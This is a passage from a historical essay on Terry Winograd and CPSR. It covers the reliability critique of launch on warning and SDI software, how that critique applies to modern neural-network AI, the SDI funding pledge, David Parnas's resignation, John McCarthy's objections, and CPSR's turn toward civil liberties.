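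Other overlaps are only in timing. Winograd joined CPSR's board in the year of the *Bulletin* article. He became president in the year that the American Society for Information Science named his book the best in its field, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. These dates alone don't show that his philosophy led him to CPSR, or that CPSR had adopted it.

Winograd disagreed, telling Vendelø that his leaving AI and the founding of CPSR were "really separate". Fear of nuclear war drew him to the organisation, which he described as "not philosophically oriented but politically oriented", and it was never concerned with whether AI was right or wrong in theory. He recalled that CPSR took up SDI as its key issue because the programme relied on invalid assumptions about computing. He was looking back from 2000, and people's ideas are rarely that separate. But his account fits the case that Ornstein,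 Smith and Suchman made in the *Bulletin*, since they could base it on a claim about computer systems in general.

### Whether the case needs the philosophy

American officials had for decades argued on practical grounds against launch on warning, a policy of firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack and before the enemy's warheads arrive. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show that while the Thule radar was still in preparation, analysts for the National Security Council questioned whether the US should rely on a warning system to launch missiles it could not recall. According to a witness, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara furiously told a general that the country would never launch on warning while he and President Kennedy were in office. In 1979 William Odom, a White House official, wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough", and that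 the American missiles would in any case hit empty silos.

Supporters of the policy mostly argued from deterrence. Harold Brown, who became Carter's defense secretary, thought that the possibility of a quick launch made a Soviet attack on American missiles "relatively risky and unattractive". Someone can accept that sensors make mistakes and still hold this view if they think the deterrent is worth the risk. Winograd's philosophy and CPSR's computer science don't settle how to weigh deterrence against that risk.

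The practical argument also reached people who did not share CPSR's politics. Finn and DuPont note that David Parnas, the former SDI adviser who thought the programme's goals unattainable, did not share all of CPSR's objections to computing in nuclear weapons research. The argument was also easy to explain to the public. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky says he believes his June 1985 article in *The Atlantic* was the first in a popular publication to explain why software would be a serious problem for SDI.

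Better technology might defeat a practical argument. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an article that takes its title from Smith's warning, tries to rule this out. It argues that a computer can judge reliably only if someone has described in advance every circumstance that might affect the judgement, and that this is impossible in principle for launch on warning. If that is right, better technology will not help. But the argument depends on the premise that computers need such a description, which Winograd and Flores also relied on.

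CPSR's case could rest on a weaker claim, that the system will meet some situations its designers did not anticipate and that testing cannot show which ones. Borning pointed out that, as far as the public knew, the American and Soviet command systems had never been on high alert at the same time. The highest level of American warning conference had never met, and only a nuclear war would test the systems fully.

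This version of the argument would be weaker if a computer became clearly better than officers at recognising a real attack, because keeping people in charge would then make mistakes more likely. But convincing evidence of that seems hard to get, since it would require the same tests that nobody can run. Smith's proposal to slow the weapons down avoids the choice between the computer and the officers.

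### AI that learns from data

Winograd and Flores wrote about programs whose designers chose the symbols and rules by hand. With a neural network, engineers choose the training examples, the structure of the network and the measure of success, but nobody writes down which objects exist or how they relate. So the first step of the book's argument doesn't describe the most capable AI systems of 2026. These systems can discuss almost any subject, write complex software and prove new theorems. They also have no trouble with the question about water in the refrigerator, so human writing evidently gives them enough of the background needed to understand it.

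Winograd foresaw part of this. In 2000 he told Vendelø that researchers in his student days had argued heatedly about whether a computer needed full logical understanding to recognise speech. Dictation programs had since reached accuracies of up to 90% without it. He expected the next 20 years to bring more such successes, from statistics and processing power rather than from insight into how people think, and he was right about the method. But he also thought, wrongly, it now seems, that AI was much further off than its proponents believed and that the missing science would come from biology, "not out of more computer development".

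Winograd has returned to the subject several times since 2023, including in Boston Review's discussion "The AI We Deserve". In August 2023 he talked about language, cognition and his politics as a technologist on The Gradient Podcast. In October 2025 he and Suchman held a public conversation, Bay Area Science's *Generative Frictions*, about what CPSR's founding and a debate between the two of them in the 1990s mean for AI today. In that debate, Suchman had objected that software based on Winograd and Flores' theory of conversation forced people's messages into fixed categories, a complaint similar to the one Winograd and Flores had made about AI.

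His clearest recent statement is the abstract for a seminar talk, *What's up with AI?*, in which he calls himself "neither a doomer nor a booster". He writes that large language models have "no real understanding or intention", although they often create the illusion that they do. He thinks they can still be useful if people always provide "the foundation of care". This claim is more cautious than the book's because it doesn't identify any task that the models will fail at, but that also means it gives little help in deciding when to trust one. A system might be more accurate than a person even if it lacks real understanding, and real understanding wouldn't necessarily prevent a terrible mistake.

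The change in technology weakens the reliability argument less. A neural network can behave badly in situations unlike those it learned from, and engineers may struggle to identify these situations because nobody wrote out the network's model of the world. The engineers at Thule could find that the moon was missing from their system's model and block its echoes, but a neural network may have no single rule to correct. In a war, the enemy would also look for situations that the network handles badly, as the aircraft did in DARPA's radar story.

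Engineers would have no real nuclear attacks to train the network on. They would have to use simulations, and Smith had already pointed out that a simulation is based on its designers' model and cannot test whether that model fits the world. A modern AI system given the Thule data might well identify the moon as a possible cause, so it could be a useful adviser to the officers on duty. But its record on simulated attacks would still be poor grounds for letting it launch the missiles.

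## What Winograd wanted computer professionals and CPSR to do

Computer scientists who accepted Winograd's criticism of military funding had several options. The most direct was to refuse the money, as Thurston did at Princeton, though this could mean giving up some of the research. Another was to accept it with conditions, as Stanford and other universities tried to do when they rejected pre-publication review. Some people looked for employers that didn't depend on the Pentagon, such as PARC. Finn and DuPont mention a Boston group, High Technology Professionals for Peace, that tried to find people jobs outside defence contracting. Researchers could also say publicly what a military system could not do, whoever paid their salaries.

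Winograd belonged to Computer People for Peace, an activist group that organised nationally in the late 1960s and early 1970s. He worked in DARPA-funded laboratories for much of that time, so he probably didn't think then that opposing war meant refusing all military money. By the 1980s he was mainly speaking and writing. In 1987 Stanford's student newspaper quoted him as saying people who understand computer systems agreed that the computing part of SDI couldn't work. It is less clear whether he thought other researchers should turn down every military grant.

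John McCarthy, his colleague at Stanford, denied that there was any such agreement. McCarthy pointed out that some very large programs, including one for telephone switching, had worked the first time they were used. He thought that a well-tested SDI program might get through a single attack despite its remaining bugs. The telephone comparison is fairly weak, because engineers can watch ordinary calls and nobody is trying to defeat the exchange. But McCarthy also noticed that SDI's critics were mainly people who had opposed every other defence programme, and he suspected that the computing problems just gave them another argument. CPSR couldn't easily dismiss that suspicion, because it had grown out of an anti-war mailing list.

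### The SDI pledge

In the spring of 1985, SDI officials began an aggressive campaign to recruit academic researchers and received about 3,000 inquiries. Opponents responded with a pledge of non-participation, which faculty at Cornell and the University of Illinois wrote and circulated to science, computing and engineering departments across the country. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to do the same. Thomsen (2018) reprints the full text in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*.

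The signers believed that a shield reliable enough to protect the population was technically impossible and that a more limited one would speed up the arms race. They expected SDI to restrict academic freedom more than other funders did, since its officials openly conceded that successful unclassified projects might become classified. They also argued that researchers who took the money would lend their universities' names to the programme and help it win support in Congress, even if they personally opposed it.

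By 1986 about 3,850 faculty members and senior researchers had signed the pledge, along with 2,850 graduate students and junior researchers. At Princeton, 42 of 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics and 25 of 42 mathematics faculty had signed by October 1985, according to the newspaper report *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*. One organiser expected that refusing the money would probably hurt individual researchers. Clark Thompson and seven others at Berkeley, including the theorists Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, signed their own declaration, *Statement on Star Wars* (Thompson, Lawler and colleagues, 1985). The national totals don't show how much research the pledge prevented, because many signers may never have wanted SDI funding.

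Winograd followed the campaign at Stanford. The Online Archive of California's *Professional files*, a list of some of his papers, includes folders titled "SDI Pledge at Stanford" and "SDI Boycott Updates". The titles don't show whether he signed the pledge or helped organise it, or how many of his colleagues signed.

The campaign at Stanford asked people to do more than make a promise about their own research. In 1987 Stanford Action for Nuclear Disarmament circulated a brochure that urged readers to expose SDI research on campus and create a political climate in which it would be difficult to accept more SDI money. McCarthy (1987) wrote to the student newspaper that sending the brochure to faculty was an attempt to intimidate them. He asked how the group proposed to stop him from seeking SDI money for research on automatically checking proofs that SDI programs were correct, and what academic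 freedom it would allow people who felt some obligation to help with defence.

People who disliked SDI could share this worry. Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer who had directed ARPA in the early 1960s, had deep concerns about the programme's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about restraining university research or pressing colleagues to refuse the money. Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* that SDI funding was itself the result of political pressure. He thought scientists should be free to resist that pressure and to tell other scientists they were doing so.

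The academic freedom objection seems strong against the Stanford brochure but weak against the pledge. Signers gave up SDI money only for themselves, and colleagues who disagreed could still apply for it. In a department where three-quarters of the faculty had signed, others might have felt real pressure, particularly those without tenure, but any opinion held by most of a department can create the same pressure.

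### Parnas's narrower refusal

David Parnas had worked much more directly on weapons than Winograd had. In an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he recalled that he reviewed a computer design for the US Navy in 1971, found it "incredibly inept" and joined an effort that succeeded in stopping it after several years. In 1978 he began a project to rewrite the navigation and weapon delivery software for a fighter jet.

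In May 1985 the SDI office asked Parnas to join its panel on computing in support of battle management, which paid $1,000 a day (Parnas 1988, *SDI*). He resigned at the end of June. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, he decided to resign after two weeks of writing papers on the programming problems. The main problem was that nobody could test the software unless the United States was under attack. Charles Seitz, a Caltech computer scientist who stayed on the panel, wasn't convinced that the system was feasible or that it was infeasible. Other critics thought Parnas had acted too hastily, since the panel existed to explore such problems and try to solve them.

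This answer doesn't meet Parnas's objection. He thought that the problems were insoluble, not just hard, and that the public was being misled, in which case staying on would have helped to mislead it. Some people suggested funding SDI anyway because it would produce good research. Parnas wrote a separate essay against this, arguing that military funding of computing research was inefficient and ineffective. He had heard a cruder version of the argument for funding from scientists who knew that the shield Reagan described wasn't real and told him that the programme was good for their laboratories.

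Parnas still didn't oppose all military work. He refused to work on nuclear weapons for any country, but he approved of developing precise weapons that could be used against armed forces without harming others, ideally under the control of an international police force. By 1987 he wanted no more contracts with the American military, which he did not regard as a force for security in the world. He would consider contracts that improved the security of smaller countries, such as Canada, where he lived. He had expected to lose all his military contracts at once when he spoke out, and was surprised to keep them.

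Parnas was a valuable ally for CPSR because nobody could plausibly accuse him of opposing every defence programme. The group sold copies of his reports through its newsletter and published his explanation of why he would not work on SDI. In 1987 it gave him the first of its annual Norbert Wiener Awards. He and Seitz spoke in a 1985 debate on SDI's software that CPSR's Boston chapter helped organise. Bowyer (2002) used their presentations as the core of a teaching module on safety-critical software.

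Computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, took a position that accepted the choices of both Parnas and the people who signed the pledge. In *Computing, research, and war* they argued that responsible professionals didn't have to refuse military support, though some were justified in doing so. They said responsibility required people to reflect on the social and political setting of their work and debate it openly. To encourage this, they taught an undergraduate course on military computing in 1987. They found little money for such teaching and research, and they wrote that people who pursued these questions had trouble getting jobs or promotion.

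### Political motives and technical arguments

Winograd had joined CPSR for political reasons. He told Vendelø that Marvin Minsky valued the progress of intelligence for its own sake, while he himself had always been more political and social and put other human values first. CPSR still had to decide how much of its members' politics belonged in its public statements.

In the first newsletter, in 1983, Lucy Suchman and John Larson described a compromise in which members could discuss the morality of technologies designed for global war at local meetings, while in public the group would comment specifically on the role of computers in nuclear weapons. Brian Cantwell Smith argued for keeping to technical points, but he still put a moral judgement into CPSR's general statement, writing that its members deplored the use of their skills for weapons that added more to "our common peril" than to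 security. Finn and DuPont therefore describe early CPSR as making moral arguments on the basis of technical expertise, which seems right.

Suchman and Smith did more than Winograd to frame this dispute. He took part in the early discussions, and his papers include an exchange from August 1982 about whether "purely" technical expertise could serve political ends, but it doesn't show which side he took. Severo Ornstein did the most to start CPSR, and he, Smith and Suchman wrote its best-known technical critique. Winograd's most distinctive contribution in these years was probably to make research funding one of CPSR's subjects, through his 1984 newsletter articles.

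### President at the end of the Cold War

When Winograd became CPSR's president in 1987, Gary Chapman had been its executive director for two years. Chapman, a former Army Special Forces medic, wrote often about computers in warfare and co-edited the book *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?* According to the Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, he warned in the newsletter that "automating our ignorance of how to cope with war" would only produce more disaster.

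Chapman also played a larger part than Winograd in CPSR's move into civil liberties, which began almost by accident. In December 1987 he told Winograd in an email that he and Ornstein had wanted more variety in the newsletter and had been receiving good articles on civil liberties. Civil liberties activists began to see CPSR as an ally only after Chapman and Ornstein published these articles.

Local chapters and working groups chose their own projects, so Winograd, as president, was not responsible for everything CPSR did. During his term, its members studied SDI's planned National Test Bed, condemned the internet worm that Robert Morris released in 1988, and examined the FBI's plans for a national crime database. They argued that the database threatened privacy and was too unreliable, since it might produce false matches. The FBI dropped a proposed feature for tracking people's movements,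 including those of people not charged with any crime, and publicly credited CPSR's report for the decision.

CPSR was at its largest in 1988–89, with 21 chapters and 3,100 dues-paying members. By then the Cold War was ending, and CPSR's leaders disagreed about whether to keep working on the reliability of military systems, take up several subjects or close down. Winograd raised the question in his closing speech at the 1989 annual meeting in Washington. According to the newsletter's report, he said CPSR's early work had helped to avoid imminent military and social dangers from computers. He then asked what the new threats and opportunities meant for the group, and urged it to find ways of using computers "to benefit people everywhere".

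The speech was more a call for a new purpose than a plan. It came when foundations had stopped giving CPSR money and the group was in danger of being unable to pay its staff. Membership fell by about a third, to 2,100, by 1991, and to 1,800 by 1995. Fear of nuclear war had led people to join, and the decline of that fear is the most obvious explanation for their leaving, although Chapman's departure and the group's financial trouble probably contributed.

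In 1990 the new Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), whose founders included Mitch Kapor and John Perry Barlow, gave CPSR $275,000 for work on civil liberties online. The donation was the largest in CPSR's history and probably saved it from collapse, but the next newsletter barely mentioned the group's usual topics. CPSR still publicly criticised Lotus Marketplace, a consumer database from the company Kapor had founded. But the earmarked grant had redirected its attention, much as Winograd and Thompson feared that Pentagon money redirected computer science.

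### Winograd's objection to the civil liberties work

Winograd was no longer president when CPSR's leaders met in early 1991 to discuss its direction, but he stayed on the board until 1996. In a statement he sent before the meeting, he objected that most of the civil liberties work was coming from "lawyers, not computer professionals", who were making legal and social arguments. He felt that his own professional knowledge and experience had little to do with it, and he thought the same was true of most members. He suggested splitting CPSR into one organisation that would pursue civil liberties and another that would be a "left-wing computer-professional community".

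His proposal is the clearest evidence that he wanted CPSR's members to share a politics and to speak publicly about subjects they understood better than other people did. Dependence on military funding met this standard, unlike constitutional law, because computer scientists knew from experience how they got their grants.

Ornstein agreed with him, and couldn't see how CPSR's expertise qualified it to comment on most of the underlying problems. Suchman had long had a more general complaint, that people used "drift" and "development" as names for the same course. Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the work on reliability, especially of military systems, and thought it wrong to assume that world events had made that work irrelevant.

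The FBI case counts against the strictest version of Winograd's objection, since computer professionals had used the kind of argument they knew best to protect civil liberties. CPSR's Washington office, under the lawyer Marc Rotenberg, was also effective at lobbying. But Winograd's concern was that the organisation was losing what had made it worth listening to, and he hadn't said that the work was useless. Finn and DuPont similarly trace early CPSR's authority to its members' willingness to question technology they understood. Something like the split he suggested happened in 1994, when CPSR and another group launched the Electronic Privacy Information Center under Rotenberg, though there is no sign that Winograd's proposal caused it.

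### Beneficial uses and secure jobs

McCarthy had challenged CPSR's idea of responsibility years earlier, in a 1984 draft note titled *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*. He argued that part of the profession's duty was to recognise how computers could improve society and to help bring this about. He complained that most organisations used computers to do their old work more cheaply, with less skilled staff. He thought universities and the public sector were especially complacent because they faced no competition. He proposed an organisation to advocate better uses and suggested calling it Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, presumably to mock CPSR, which already had that name.

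McCarthy's serious point was that delaying a useful technology can do harm, just as building a dangerous one can. CPSR's members could accept this and still object to SDI, and in practice they came to share much of his aim. They ran conferences on involving workers in the design of the systems they used, and they promoted community computer networks. In a 1989 speech, Winograd expressed a hope of benefiting people everywhere, which was close to what McCarthy had written in his note.

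McCarthy's first example suggests why the warnings were also needed. He wanted to eliminate bogus medical and legal degrees with databases that recorded each holder's age, sex, eye colour and perhaps fingerprints. This has a real benefit but also puts privacy at risk, and CPSR's members soon raised that kind of risk with the FBI.

Finn and DuPont admire CPSR's early members but criticise their position as elite professionals, who usually had secure jobs and the freedom to choose their research. Many of the people who made Silicon Valley's chips were immigrant women who worked with toxic chemicals, and firms there dismissed workers who tried to organise unions. For these workers, responsible computing would have included safe workplaces, clean water and basic rights. CPSR's members presented their activism as a moral choice by professionals, which helped them avoid retaliation from employers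 and funders.

The criticism applies to the SDI pledge as well, since refusing a grant is easier for someone with tenure. Yet more than 40% of the people who signed were graduate students or junior researchers, so people without secure jobs also pledged to refuse. CPSR also took up some of the wider issues. One of its groups worked on safety, privacy and equality in the workplace. Chapman's 21st Century Project helped a successful campaign to make Sematech, a chip-making consortium partly funded by the Pentagon, consult labour unions and environmental organisations.

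Winograd thought computer professionals should speak mainly about what their training and experience qualify them to judge. That rule clearly covers software for missile defence, but it may not cover the solvents in a chip factory. Finn and DuPont would prefer a broader idea of responsibility, and they present CPSR as a precedent for later activism, including the Tech Workers Coalition and employee protests at Google. They admire CPSR members' willingness to act against their own economic interests, but they don't claim that the later protesters learned this from CPSR.
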